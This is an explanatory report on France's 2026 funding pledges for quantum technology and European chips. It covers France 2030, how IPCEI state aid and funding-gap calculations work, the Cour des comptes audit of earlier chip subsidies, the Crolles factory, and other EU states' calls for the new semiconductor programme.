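# France's May 2026 pledge of €1 billion for quantum technology and €550 million for European chips

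## What Macron announced on 22 May 2026

On 22 May 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that the state intended to spend a further €1 billion on France's national quantum strategy from 2026 to 2030, and €550 million on French projects within a new European semiconductor programme. Both sums are to come from France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that the state launched in 2021.

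The two sums concern industries at very different stages. The chip industry is an established business with paying customers. A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors, microscopic switches that store data and do arithmetic. Many companies that design chips own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. In the week of the announcement, the French designer VSORA received the first units of its Jotunn 8 chip from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, the start-up news site Maddyness reported. Jotunn 8 is an AI accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic used to train or run AI models. Operators install accelerators by the thousand in data centres.

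An ordinary computer works with bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of both. For certain problems, this lets it reach an answer in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary machine. A physical qubit is a single qubit in hardware, such as an atom, a particle of light or a tiny superconducting circuit. Physical qubits make errors often, which is the main reason today's machines are of limited use. *France announces billion-euro boost for quantum computing* (Fontemaggi, AFP, 2026) lists drug development, materials science and the cracking of encryption among the hoped-for applications.

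### The forum at Bruyères-le-Châtel

Macron spoke at a European forum on computing, quantum technology and semiconductors at the Très Grand Centre de Calcul (TGCC, "very large computing centre") in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The centre belongs to the CEA, the state agency for atomic energy research, which works for civilian and military customers. According to the CEA (2026), which hosted the forum, the audience consisted of researchers, industrialists, start-ups and European policymakers, and the day began with round tables on how to move research into industry and how to fund it at European level. Macron spoke after the round tables, with the prime minister and several other members of the government present.

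On the same visit, Macron toured Lucy, a quantum computer that the French company Quandela built to compute with particles of light. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, and Bruno Bonnell, the secretary general for investment, had inaugurated it five weeks earlier. EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputers, acquired the machine, and France 2030 paid part of the cost, according to *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) by GENCI, the agency that procures supercomputers for French research. Lucy is a small example of the joint European purchasing that Macron went on to ask for.

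### The €1 billion for quantum technology

The government put out two press releases that day, one for each sum. The quantum release, *Souveraineté technologique* (2026), announced an update of the national quantum strategy and a further €1 billion through France 2030 for 2026–2030. The billion extends a strategy that dates from 2021, and the government's larger totals combine the new money with earlier funding and private investment.

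The money covers more than computers. The government announced "five strategic axes" but listed six: research and development on hardware; quantum software, including the layer that connects programs to the machine; fundamental and applied research on computing; sensors and communications; training and the recruitment of foreign talent; and a shared European ambition. It gave no amount for any of them. Olivier Ezratty, a French specialist who writes the blog Opinions Libres, remarked in *Actualités quantiques de mai 2026* (2026) that sensors and communications had no sums or programmes assigned to them.

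The most definite item is PROQCIMA, the defence ministry's programme to buy prototypes of a universal quantum computer from French companies. The government said it would double the defence contracts for the programme's next two phases and raise its technical target. Some of the €1 billion should also help pay for future European purchases of computers. Ezratty and Maddyness both mention this French co-financing, but neither gives a figure for it.

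### The €550 million for chips

In the second release, the French government's *Souveraineté européenne* (2026), ministers announced that France would take part in the IPCEI on Advanced Semiconductor Technologies (IPCEI AST). An IPCEI (Important Project of Common European Interest) is an EU procedure that lets several member states subsidise linked industrial projects from their own budgets. France, Germany and the Netherlands had coordinated preparations for IPCEI AST.

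The €550 million is the budget of a French call for projects under France 2030, not a payment into a common European fund or the budget of the whole programme. Companies and laboratories apply, and the state chooses among them. Other participating countries decide on and pay for their own subsidies. On 22 May, the government had not selected any projects, but it promised to open the call "in the coming weeks". It later did so and set 1 September 2026 as the closing date.

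The chip funding covers more than AI. The government launched the call to identify the most strategic technologies and industrial projects up to 2035, and introduced the subject with cars, telephones and the defence industry. In its release, it cited AI as a reason why demand for chips is growing. Macron put more emphasis on AI in his speech, telling the forum that the money would finance research and industrialisation on "technologies relevant to artificial intelligence and data centers", as translated in The Quantum Insider's *France Adds €1.55 Billion for Quantum and Semiconductor Development* (2026). The release is the better guide to the scope of the funding because it describes the call through which the state will award the money.

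Macron also promised a new national electronics strategy for July, covering the period to 2035. The government presented it on 1 December. Lausson (2026) pointed out in *La France a un plan pour s'imposer dans les puces pour IA* that the strategy's €550 million is the same money announced in May, not additional funding.

### Where the money comes from

Macron announced France 2030 in October 2021 as a plan to change what French industry makes. It covers nuclear power, the decarbonisation of factories, electric vehicles, health, space, digital technology and AI. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, under the prime minister, steers the plan. The environment agency ADEME, the research funder ANR, the public investment bank Bpifrance and the Banque des Territoires carry it out. The plan has two overall spending targets, half for decarbonising the economy and half for "emerging actors",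 such as newer innovative firms.

By the fifth anniversary of France 2030, the state had committed more than €42.5 billion of the €54 billion to almost 9,300 projects, according to the Élysée's *Cinq ans de France 2030* (2026). Committed money has been assigned to a project, which is a firmer step than a pledge. But recipients may still wait years for the cash, so the €42.5 billion is not the amount paid out.

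More than six months after the announcement, the French government still described the additional €1 billion for quantum as money to come. In the government's *France 2030 célèbre ses 5 ans à L'Elysée*, dated 4 December 2026, the investment secretariat put the money still to be committed at €10 billion, though subtraction gives €11.5 billion. It listed the quantum funding among its priorities, along with microelectronics, for which it gave no amount. The May announcement had used a stronger verb, *engager*, which the secretariat also uses for money it has already assigned to projects.

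The "additional" €1 billion is new to the quantum strategy, but it doesn't enlarge France 2030, which was a €54 billion plan both in December and in the May press releases. It takes up about a tenth of the money the secretariat says is left in the plan, leaving less for batteries, health and agriculture, which are also on the list.

### How the summaries differ

Much of the press coverage blurred these distinctions, and so did Macron. His post on X that day combined the two pledges into one rounded figure, €1.5 billion "for quantum and for semiconductors". The Azerbaijani news agency Report reproduced the post in *Macron* (2026), whose headline assigned the whole €1.5 billion to quantum technologies, although the article's first sentence also mentions semiconductors.

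Other reports had smaller problems. The summary at the top of The Quantum Insider's article followed the speech in tying the €550 million only to AI and data centres. *Macron combines industrial ambition with strategic state action*, an opinion piece on the British political site Lib Dem Voice, had France committing the €1 billion "immediately", although the government had spread it over the years to 2030. AFP described the €1 billion as funding for quantum computing, which leaves out sensors, communications and training. Quantum Computing Report (2026) correctly wrote that France would commit €550 million to a future European programme, but a reader who doesn't know how an IPCEI works will probably picture a contribution to a shared fund. Patton (2026), for Reuters, reported the two sums separately, with €1 billion for the quantum strategy and €550 million to support microelectronics.

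### The reasons given

The main theme of the day was sovereignty, by which Macron and the ministers meant that France and Europe should be able to make, or at least be sure of obtaining, the technology their economies and armies depend on. AFP quoted Macron's warning that "technological dependencies will more and more become industrial and strategic dependencies".

The ministers gave more specific reasons for funding chips, saying that the spread of AI is increasing demand and that geopolitical tension is increasing the risk that supplies fail. This part of the case is more solid because manufacturers of cars and weapons already need chips, and an interruption would hurt them at once. It supports producing chips in Europe but does not establish which kinds, which the government left to the call for projects.

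The ministers' case for quantum is longer-term. They expect the technology to transform chemistry, health, energy and defence, and they noted that a quantum computer could weaken the encryption that now protects messages, web browsing and payments. The encryption argument is weaker than it seems, because a foreign machine that could break today's codes would endanger French communications whether or not France had its own, and the remedy is to change the codes. The government gives a better argument in the same release. It wants a wholly European supply chain, free of other countries' export restrictions, because a state that relies on foreign quantum computers could be barred from buying them.

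The ministers also pointed to competition, writing that the United States and China were putting billions into their national champions. The Trump administration had announced equity stakes in nine quantum companies the day before. "The speed of our competitors requires that we shift into a higher gear", Macron said. He also told the forum that "we have the means to be the winners of this race", according to Reuters. The Quantum Insider, citing *Le Monde*, reported that one of his advisers was more cautious and said the French effort only made sense within a Europe-wide strategy.

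Independence from the United States is a matter of degree. Also on 22 May, Alice & Bob, one of the five companies in PROQCIMA, announced an investment from the venture capital arm of the American chip company Nvidia. The amount is not public, but Ezratty put it at several tens of millions of euros. The money is private and is not part of either pledge.

### What Macron asked of the EU

Macron devoted a good part of the speech to requests to the European Union, to which he attached no sum. France wants member states to buy quantum computers together, in large numbers, under the Quantum Act, an EU law planned for 2027. This would give European manufacturers orders that no single country would place. Maddyness named Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Poland as the intended partners, though it referred to supercomputers, while the government's release refers to quantum computers.

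Macron also wants a "European preference", under which public buyers would favour equipment from European suppliers. For chips, this would be introduced through the revision of the Chips Act, the EU's 2023 regulation on semiconductors. France hopes to ally with Germany and the Netherlands on the revision, and hopes for a rule requiring EuroHPC's contracts to include a minimum of European added value.

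Macron said that European rules keep banks and insurers from financing innovation, while American companies invest on the scale of a continent. He wanted those rules loosened and competition policy "adapted and modernised to allow champions to emerge". He also asked for more public money, through a larger EU budget for 2028–2034 and a joint European loan for research in critical technologies. Germany, among others, has resisted common borrowing before, so the loan was perhaps the request least likely to succeed.

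Macron also urged the French research organisations CEA, CNRS and Inria to form a "European research and technology coalition". According to Science|Business, the partners he had in mind were the Helmholtz, Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes in Germany, TNO in the Netherlands and Imec in Belgium.

The EU announced plans for quantum investment later in the year. Euronews reported them on 25 November in *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026).

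Macron called the next 18 to 24 months decisive, but he had less than a year left in office when he spoke and cannot stand again, so someone else will be president for at least the last six of those months. He also faced a divided parliament. The quantum money runs to 2030, and the EU budget he wants to enlarge does not begin until 2028. The government has asked a committee to choose priority industries for the successor to France 2030 and expects its report on 1 March 2027.

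## How France and the EU subsidised chips, 2018 to early 2026

France had been subsidising its chip industry for more than twenty years when Macron pledged the €550 million. From 2003 the state ran four successive Nano programmes, and in 2022 it launched a much larger electronics strategy. The French government described the strategy it was preparing in May 2026 as the successor to both. Two earlier rounds, in 2018 and 2023, used the same IPCEI procedure as the new one, so they are the best guide to how fast the money is likely to be paid out and what it might achieve. *Le soutien à la filière des semi-conducteurs* (2026), published a month before the pledge by France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, contains the first full count of what the state, local authorities and the EU had promised and paid.

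### How an IPCEI works

EU governments may not normally give companies subsidies that distort competition in the single market. Article 107(3)(b) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an exception for important projects of common European interest. The European Commission, which polices state aid, published criteria for such projects in 2014 and revised them at the end of 2021, after France and Germany had pressed for an easier procedure. Seux and Spyratos (2024) explain the rules in *Les projets importants d'intérêt européen commun, un outil de politique industrielle européenne*, written on behalf of the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which runs the French side of the chip projects.

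To start an IPCEI, governments agree on a common priority, and at least four must take part. Each government then holds a call for projects, like the French one for the €550 million, and picks its candidates. The DGE opened its call for the 2023 chip IPCEI in October 2020, a year before France 2030 existed, so it was choosing projects without knowing what its budget would be.

Next, officials combine the national lists and sort the companies into technical fields, such as sensors or power electronics. The companies have to cooperate across borders. One field in the 2018 IPCEI covered low-power chips made with FD-SOI (fully depleted silicon-on-insulator), a way of building transistors developed largely in French laboratories.

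The governments then submit the package to the Commission, which examines every project. A company has to show that the market would not fund the project without aid. It might argue that competitors would benefit from its research for free, or that suppliers and customers are each waiting for the other to invest first. The Commission weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. It checks whether the aid would give the company too much market power, create more capacity than the market needs, or move a factory from one EU country to another.

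Once the Commission approves, each state signs contracts with its own companies and can begin to pay them. Companies accept this process because the aid can be very large. Under the ordinary EU rules for research aid, a big company doing applied research can receive at most 60% of its eligible costs. In an IPCEI the limit is 100%, provided the project needs that much.

The aid normally covers research and first industrial deployment, the step between a pilot line and mass production when a company installs equipment and learns to make the product reliably. It does not cover mass production, except for certain infrastructure projects that the Commission has allowed since the 2021 revision.

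In return, the companies must also provide benefits to others, which EU officials call spillovers. They have to publish results, fund doctoral students, license patents on fair terms, and let small firms and research institutes use their pilot lines. Some of these benefits must reach other countries and industries outside the project.

### Calculating the aid

The state may pay no more than the project's funding gap, the amount by which its discounted costs exceed its discounted revenues. Discounting means treating future money as worth less than money today, because investors expect a return for waiting and taking risks. The discount rate is the company's cost of capital, roughly the yearly return its shareholders and lenders expect.

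Take an invented company that plans a new production line. It spends €100 million in each of years 0, 1 and 2, then earns €60 million a year, after running costs, in years 3 to 7. In plain cash the project breaks even, with €300 million going out and €300 million coming back. At a discount rate of 10%, it does not:

- Costs: 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² ≈ €274 million
- Revenues: 60/1.1³ + 60/1.1⁴ + 60/1.1⁵ + 60/1.1⁶ + 60/1.1⁷ ≈ €188 million
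- Funding gap: about €86 million

The state may therefore give the company aid worth up to about €86 million, the amount that gives investors exactly the 10% return they expect. Without the aid, they would earn more by investing elsewhere, so the Commission reasons that they would not build the line.

The €86 million is a value in year 0. If the state paid in three equal instalments in years 0, 1 and 2, it could pay a total of about €94 million. This is probably one reason why aid can exceed the funding gap in official tables. In the 2023 IPCEI, the Franco-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics had a gap of between €300 million and €400 million and authorised aid of €452 million.

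The result depends heavily on assumptions. At a discount rate of 8%, the gap in the example shrinks to about €73 million, and at 12% it grows to about €97 million. The company itself forecasts the revenues, and it benefits from a low forecast.

The clawback clause is supposed to correct for this. Suppose the invented company ends up earning €80 million a year. Its revenues would then be worth about €251 million and the true gap only €23 million, so about €63 million of the aid would have been unnecessary. The state could demand some or all of that back, depending on the contract.

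In the 2023 chip IPCEI, the clause applies only to companies with more than €50 million of aid. These companies have to keep separate accounts for the project and have their auditors approve the figures every year. But outsiders can't check the calculation because it uses unpublished numbers, including the cost of capital. No company had repaid anything by the time of the audit, and the Cour des comptes does not expect the clauses to take effect before 2028.

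### The IPCEIs of 2018 and 2023

The 2018 chip IPCEI was the first IPCEI in any industry. The 2023 one, whose official name is IPCEI ME/CT (microelectronics and communication technologies), was more than four times as large. Seux and Spyratos and the Cour des comptes give these figures, which go back to the Commission's decisions:

| | 2018 IPCEI | 2023 IPCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission approval | 18 December 2018 | 8 June 2023 |
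| Countries | 5 (Austria joined later) | 14 |
| Companies | 29 | 56 |
| Projects | 43 | 68 |
| Maximum aid, all countries | €1.75 billion (€1.9 billion with Austria) | €8.1 billion |
| Maximum aid, France | about €0.3 billion | about €1 billion |
| Expected private investment | about €6 billion | €13.7 billion |

The aid figures are ceilings, and say nothing about how much the states went on to pay.

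France carried out its part of the 2018 IPCEI through a wider programme, Nano 2022, which also paid for projects under other aid rules. The state budgeted €878 million for Nano 2022 and had paid €828 million by June 2025. STMicroelectronics, Soitec, Lynred, Murata, UMS and X-Fab led the work. Soitec, which makes the wafers that other firms build chips on, also received the programme's only loan. It drew €163 million of the €200 million on offer and has until 2032 to repay it.

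The planners of Nano 2022 wanted better chips for cars, connected devices, aerospace and defence, and had given up on the race to make transistors ever smaller. The programme had no target for the number of chips made in France. The priorities changed when chip shortages during the pandemic stopped car factories. The OECD estimated that the shortage cost Germany up to 0.5% of GDP in the first nine months of 2021.

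Macron presented the new electronics strategy in Crolles, near Grenoble, in July 2022. The French government promised "more than €5 billion" from France 2030 in its press kit, *Électronique 2030* (2022). It expected total investment of more than €16 billion, about 5,700 direct jobs and a 90% increase in France's capacity to make chips by 2026 or 2027. It also set aside about €800 million for research, twice as much as before. Part of this went to FAMES, a pilot line at the CEA's electronics laboratory in Grenoble for the next generation of FD-SOI.

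The €5 billion figure is slightly imprecise. The state funding listed in the audit adds up to €4.6 billion, and the total exceeds €5 billion only if EU money for the same projects is included.

The biggest change was that France would now also subsidise the construction of a large factory. The first three Nano programmes had funded only research, and the 2018 IPCEI had added first industrial deployment.

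France's €1 billion share of the 2023 IPCEI also came out of this strategy. STMicroelectronics and Soitec were due to receive about 63% of it. The other ten companies included customers of the chip industry such as Renault, Valeo and Airbus. Germany planned to spend €4.5 billion, more than half of the aid from all 14 countries. German aid covered 44% to 54% of each project's eligible costs, compared with 23% to 32% in France.

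### The 2023 Chips Act

The EU's Chips Act came into force in September 2023, and the Commission proposed replacing it in June 2026 (Commission européenne, *Règlement sur les puces 2.0*, 2026). The 2023 law supports research and pilot lines such as FAMES, allows governments to subsidise factories that would make Europe's chip supply more secure, and sets up a system for coordinating governments in a shortage.

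The usual figure for the Chips Act is €43 billion of public money, which the Commission hoped private investors would match. National governments, rather than the EU, were to provide about €35 billion of this. The largest part, €21.9 billion, was an estimate of the aid they might give to factories. Another €8.1 billion was the 2023 IPCEI, so adding the IPCEI to the Chips Act total counts that money twice.

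The goal was to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, from less than 10%. The French government expected the market to double between 2021 and 2030, in which case European sales would have to roughly quadruple for Europe's share to double.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the investments would not be enough. It cited Europe's weak starting position in advanced chips, the cost of energy, and the Commission's dependence on national governments and private companies for most of the money. Chipmakers and national officials told the auditors they saw the 20% target as an ideal rather than a realistic plan.

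The Cour des comptes agreed. It asked how the Commission had arrived at 20% and which types of chips the figure covered, and nobody could provide a breakdown. It also found that the Commission had approved only six factory projects in three years, with about €12 billion of aid, none for the most advanced chips. In Germany, the American companies Intel and Wolfspeed had postponed factories for which the government had planned €10.75 billion in subsidies.

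These are strong reasons to doubt the 20% target, but the subsidies weren't necessarily a waste. Europe could miss the target by a wide margin and still end up with more secure supplies of the chips its industries use. The French auditors tried to find out whether France's subsidies had achieved at least that.

### What the Cour des comptes counted

Nobody in the French state had a complete list of the aid, and parliament had never debated it. The Cour's auditors worked from April to September 2025. A data scientist helped them search the accounts of the state and of local authorities for payments to 172 legal entities in the industry. They then asked the local authorities to confirm and complete the figures, and interviewed about sixty officials and company representatives.

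The Cour counted €8.7 billion of planned aid and €5 billion of actual payments. The state accounts for €7.7 billion of the planned aid, the EU for €715 million and local authorities for about €220 million. The Cour gives the period as 2018 to 2025, but the plans include money that the state does not expect to finish paying until 2030.

Both totals include two items that most people would not think of as chip subsidies: €1.6 billion that companies claimed through the research tax credit, which is open to any industry, and €500 million that the CEA received as part of its regular public funding. Without these, public bodies had planned about €6.6 billion and paid about €3 billion, or 45%, by June 2025. The Cour left out public shareholdings worth €3.6 billion, almost all held by the public investment bank Bpifrance, as well as the defence ministry's contracts for military chip research.

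The aid is concentrated on two recipients. Leaving aside the tax credit, STMicroelectronics accounts for a third of the planned money and 42% of the payments, and the CEA accounts for more than 30% of the planned money.

### Slow contracts, few strings

The 2018 IPCEI took more than two years to design, and the state was still signing contracts with companies at the end of 2021. Some had waited three years since submitting their projects. The delay left many partners with three years or less for research they had planned to do in four or five. Others started spending before they had a contract, and at least one lost part of its aid as a result.

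The 2023 IPCEI went faster, taking about two years from February 2022, when the governments first sent their plans to the Commission, to the first payments in early 2024. By June 2025 the state had paid €384 million of the €1.1 billion it had budgeted. A low figure is normal at that stage, because companies receive the money in instalments as they reach technical milestones and prove what they have spent. But late starts also kept the figure down, and projects linked to the car industry were running one or two years behind because the market had weakened.

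The wait matters more in chips than in most industries because products go out of date quickly. A company that wants to change its technical plans significantly has to go back to the French authorities, and sometimes to the Commission. The Cour noted that China sets up its aid in less than a year.

Small firms have particular trouble with the paperwork because they need people who can build the financial model for the funding gap and defend it in Brussels. IPCEI applications are also expensive to process. The state pays Bpifrance €55,100 to assess a project with less than €30 million of aid and draw up the contract, compared with €14,900 for an ordinary project in a France 2030 strategy. The French state also preferred large projects that would create industrial jobs. The IGF, the finance ministry's inspectorate, also recommended easier selection rules for young firms.

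Almost all the money is in grants. Repayable advances, which a company pays back only if its project succeeds, made up €1.9 million of the roughly €5 billion in the 2022 strategy. In aerospace, by contrast, the state paid out nearly €9 billion in such advances between 1971 and 2020. The Cour wants the state to favour them for chips too, but accepts that they would not work for attracting a foreign factory, since other countries offer grants. The investment secretariat told the auditors that it was aiming for advances to make up 40% to 50% of the aid, depending on how mature the technology is.

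The clawback clauses offer less protection than their total suggests. They cover €3.7 billion of grants, but €2.9 billion is for the Crolles factory. The rest is for four companies in the 2023 IPCEI: STMicroelectronics, Soitec, Aledia and Orange. Three others, Continental, Valeo and X-Fab, were each due between €48 million and €50 million, just below the threshold. That may be a coincidence, but it means the state can't recover anything from them if their projects do unusually well.

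The state asked for little else in return. Companies had to be up to date with their taxes and reach their technical milestones, and those in an IPCEI had to share knowledge and avoid serious environmental damage. Most contracts had no job targets, and companies could ask to revise any that existed.

Other governments attach stricter conditions to chip subsidies. The United States barred subsidised chipmakers from buying back their own shares and from using the money to expand in countries such as China. Japan requires companies to keep producing in the country for at least ten years and to help out in a shortage. France requires no similar commitment, so a company can take French money, meet its milestones and sell every chip abroad. This is hard to justify, because France's main purpose since 2022 has been to secure its supply of chips.

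### What the subsidies achieved

The evidence is strongest for technical progress. Evaluators of Nano 2022 rated its technologies on a standard maturity scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). The average rose from 3.5 at the start of the programme to 6.9 at the end, by which time about a quarter of the products had reached 9. Participants filed 1,486 patents. Soitec developed a new type of silicon carbide wafer for power electronics in three or four years, about half the usual time, and opened a factory to make it.

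This doesn't prove that the companies needed the subsidies. A Deloitte evaluation found that the lead companies invested about €4.60 for each euro of aid, but Deloitte could not tell how much they would have invested without the aid. The IGF tried to measure the effect statistically, using the wages companies paid to research engineers. According to the Cour des comptes, it found a decisive effect at the smallest sites and an uncertain one at the large companies.

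The study covered only six legal entities, so it isn't conclusive. But it is the audit's only attempt to separate the effect of the aid from other factors, and its findings raise doubts about a policy that gives most of its money to large organisations and creates difficulties for small ones.

The government said that Nano 2022 would create or preserve 4,000 direct jobs. The DGE later counted at least 1,795 a year at the lead companies, but this figure is partial and hard to compare with the government's promise. Employment across the industry grew by 21.5% between 2018 and 2022, and its revenue grew by 46% between 2018 and 2024, compared with 35% for the industry worldwide. Demand for chips was booming during this period, and the Cour was careful not to attribute either increase to the subsidies.

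The Cour had the least evidence on sovereignty, which was the main argument for the money. The state's only indicator was the number of large silicon wafers that STMicroelectronics produced at Crolles. At the Cour's request, the DGE surveyed the lead companies and found that their total wafer output had risen by about 50% since 2018. But a wafer count doesn't show what the chips are for, and the state has no list of the chips that French industry and the armed forces need most. Output could double without making France less exposed to a shortage of a particular component.

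The Cour therefore asked the government to map supply and demand for chips in 2026 and to set numerical targets for each type. It also wanted a yearly table of the aid and regular figures on subsidised factories' sales, because officials had been checking whether companies met their milestones but seldom whether anyone bought the products. An interim review of the 2022 strategy was due by the second half of 2026, partly to decide whether France should join IPCEI AST, and ministers announced in May that it would.

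### The Crolles factory

Most of the money in the 2022 strategy was for a single project, called Liberty. In July 2022, STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, agreed to build a factory next to STMicroelectronics' existing large one at Crolles. The two companies would share the building and equipment, with STMicroelectronics making its own chips and GlobalFoundries making chips for customers.

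The Commission authorised the aid for Liberty under the Chips Act framework, not as part of an IPCEI. The framework made it possible to subsidise ordinary production. Liberty's chips would be older, cheaper types than those used to train AI models, mainly low-power FD-SOI chips for industry and cars. Europe makes few such chips, and the Commission expected the factory to raise European capacity in its range of chips by 40%.

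The economy minister at the time, Bruno Le Maire, signed the aid contract in June 2023 and said that the project would double French chip production by 2028. France granted €2.9 billion, the largest subsidy it had ever given to an individual private project. The Cour des comptes sets out how the money divides between the two companies:

| | Planned investment | Aid granted | Aid paid by 30 June 2025 |
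|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | €3.125 billion | €1.051 billion | €574 million |
| GlobalFoundries | €4.329 billion | €1.844 billion | none |
| Total | €7.454 billion | €2.895 billion | €574 million |

STMicroelectronics has been building on schedule. GlobalFoundries was supposed to start in 2023 and finish in 2027, but by early November 2025 it had made none of its planned investments.

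The company announced $16 billion of investment in the United States in June 2025 and about €1 billion in Dresden that October, but its recent statements did not mention Crolles. The Cour suggested two possible reasons: demand from carmakers and industrial customers had been weak since 2023, and the growth was in AI, which uses more advanced chips than Crolles would make.

The state's money is reasonably safe. The state pays each company in proportion to what that company has invested, so it owes GlobalFoundries nothing so far. If the factory is built and earns more than forecast, the state could use the clawback clause to recover up to the full amount of the grants.

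The plan for French chip production has fared worse. The Crolles factory was supposed to process 620,000 wafers a year, with GlobalFoundries responsible for 58% of them. According to the 2022 press kit, the IPCEI projects would raise French capacity by about 30%, which leaves Crolles to provide roughly 60 percentage points of the promised 90% increase. Without GlobalFoundries, the total increase would be nearer 55%, even if every other project went to plan.

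GlobalFoundries' grant also accounts for much of the gap between promised and paid aid in the audit. Excluding that grant, the tax credit and the CEA's regular funding raises the share of planned aid paid out by June 2025 from 45% to 63%.

The Cour blamed the state for making a separate grant to each partner, so that nothing obliged STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries to finish the factory together. For a similar project in Dresden, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and three European partners, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, formed one company, and the German state signed a single contract with it. That allows Germany to make its €5 billion conditional on the whole factory. A single contract might not have persuaded GlobalFoundries to build in a weak market, but it would have given France more leverage over the project.

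The study of Liberty's social and economic costs and benefits was also incomplete, and nobody had independently reviewed it. French law requires such a study before the state puts more than €20 million into a civil investment, and an independent review of the study above €100 million. The Cour told the government to follow the law in future and to revise its production target if GlobalFoundries does not take part.

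## The new European chip programme, November 2024 to December 2026

Preparations for the next chip IPCEI began before the French auditors started calculating the cost of the last two. In November 2024, sixteen member states declared that they intended to launch IPCEI AST, and Germany, the Netherlands and France became its coordinators. By December 2026, Germany had chosen 38 projects and promised them more than €3 billion, while France had promised €550 million and taken applications. Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden had invited companies to come forward without committing a budget.

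### What the governments want to build

The Joint European Forum is a working group in which governments and the Commission look for subjects for new IPCEIs. In its *Call for Expressions of Interest* to Irish companies, Ireland's enterprise department (DETE) counted 15 states supporting the chip project, one fewer than signed the declaration. Both figures count governments that took part in the planning, which a government can do without paying for anything.

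The forum is also preparing two related IPCEIs, one planned by thirteen states for AI models, data and services, and one planned by eleven for data centres and cloud infrastructure. France's €550 million is only for the chip project.

The governments wrote a shared statement of purpose for IPCEI AST, which they call the central narrative. In *IPCEI on Advanced Semiconductor Technologies*, which the Dutch enterprise agency RVO published in November 2025 with a survey of companies, they concede that the Chips Act, the earlier IPCEIs and other policies "have not been enough to catch up". They say catching up is hard because a few very large firms dominate most steps of chip production, and each new factory or process costs so much that only a company with huge sales can pay for it. A newcomer needs a clearly better product and then has to expand production before its competitors respond.

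The governments conclude from this that Europe can't lead everywhere. They say it should put its money into fields where it is already strong or where nobody is established yet, and warn that spreading the money too thinly would keep Europe from leading where it could.

That argument is sound, but their list of priorities hardly follows it. They chose seven technology fields. Three are new to IPCEIs, including AI chips, and three are fields in which Europe already leads, such as power electronics. The seventh covers manufacturing equipment, design software and materials. Together the seven fields cover most of the industry, probably because 15 governments had to agree and each has its own companies to look after. Each state therefore makes the real choices when it decides which projects to pay for.

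The governments also set six goals, none of which has a numerical target or a deadline. They include moving research from the laboratory to the factory, reducing unwanted dependence on foreign suppliers, and making Europe an indispensable supplier.

More concretely, the governments want companies to build on the pilot lines that the EU set up under the Chips Act. A company would use IPCEI aid for the first industrial deployment of a process that researchers had proved on a pilot line. France has an obvious candidate in FAMES, the FD-SOI pilot line in Grenoble.

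Work on IPCEI AST began in 2024, and the German government asked companies for project ideas in June 2025. In September 2025 all the member states endorsed a declaration by the Semicon Coalition, a Dutch-led group of EU governments calling for a stronger Chips Act. The declaration gave political support to work already under way, but when the French government announced the €550 million, it presented IPCEI AST as one of the declaration's results.

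### Who has promised money

Germany is furthest ahead, having announced its selected projects in March 2026, nine months after the call for ideas. According to *Germany Selects 38 Projects for Chipmaking IPCEI* (2026), published by the German trade and investment agency GTAI, the projects range from AI chips to advanced production facilities, and about a third of the selected companies are start-ups or small and medium-sized firms. If the total is close to €3 billion, the average is about €80 million per project, and France's €550 million would fund about seven projects of that size.

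Both countries are promising less than they did for the 2023 chip IPCEI, when Germany planned €4.5 billion of aid and France about €1 billion. The French figure has fallen by almost half and the German one by up to a third, so France now promises at most 18 cents for every euro that Germany promises, down from about 22. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 figures were ceilings that the Commission had approved, while the new ones are budgets that governments announced before the Commission had approved any aid.

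Other governments have been more careful. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, looked for companies willing to take part but had not decided on a budget. It said in *Submit your project idea to participate in Europe's development* that it might finance a few projects with up to 20–30 million kronor a year (roughly €2–3 million), but that this could change. It restricted the offer to large companies, with sales of more than 500 million kronor, and to the role of associated partner, the lesser of the two funded roles.

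Austria asked companies for project outlines between 26 January and 13 February 2026. Several months later, the Austrian promotional bank aws still described the country's participation as under evaluation in *IPCEI Important Projects of Common European Interest*. Austria took part in both earlier chip IPCEIs, so its hesitation is unlikely to come from inexperience.

Finland opened a funding call three days after Macron's speech. Business Finland's *IPCEI AST (Advanced Semiconductor Technologies) funding call* (2026) gives no budget, and the agency will decide on funding only after the Commission has ruled on the projects. A Finnish company therefore has to prepare a full application, find foreign partners and pass the Commission's review before it learns whether its own government will fund it.

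| Country | Step taken | Dates | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Selected 38 projects | March 2026 | More than €3 billion |
| France | Call for projects | 16 July to 1 September 2026 | €550 million |
| Finland | Funding call | 25 May to 31 July 2026 | No amount in the call |
| Ireland | Call for expressions of interest | Until 4 February 2026 | No amount in the call |
| Sweden | Call for expressions of interest | Before the March 2026 matchmaking | No decision; perhaps SEK 20–30 million a year for a few projects |
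| Austria | Call for expressions of interest | 26 January to 13 February 2026 | None; participation under evaluation |

Even the German and French sums are budgets rather than payments, since the Commission has to approve the aid first.

The other countries' hesitation matters to French companies because an IPCEI project must involve cooperation across borders. Sweden, for instance, asked its applicants to show how they would work with organisations in at least two other member states. A French company may choose an Austrian partner and then find that Austria has decided not to join. German partners are safer because their government has picked its projects and promised money.

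### The French call for projects

Roland Lescure, the economy minister, and Sébastien Martin, the industry minister, opened the French call on 16 July 2026, eight weeks after Macron had promised it. The deadline was 1 September, which gave applicants just under seven weeks, mostly during the French summer holidays. Bpifrance ran the call and received the applications.

According to the French government's *France 2030* (2026), the call was meant to identify direct participants and associated partners. The government will choose indirect partners later, through a separate procedure. It didn't define these roles in the announcement, but they are the same across the whole programme, and DETE explained them to Irish companies in some detail.

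A direct participant is a company whose own large project forms part of the wider European project. Its government notifies the aid to the Commission, which examines the company's project individually. In return, the company can receive aid up to the project's whole funding gap. It must report every year to its government and the Commission.

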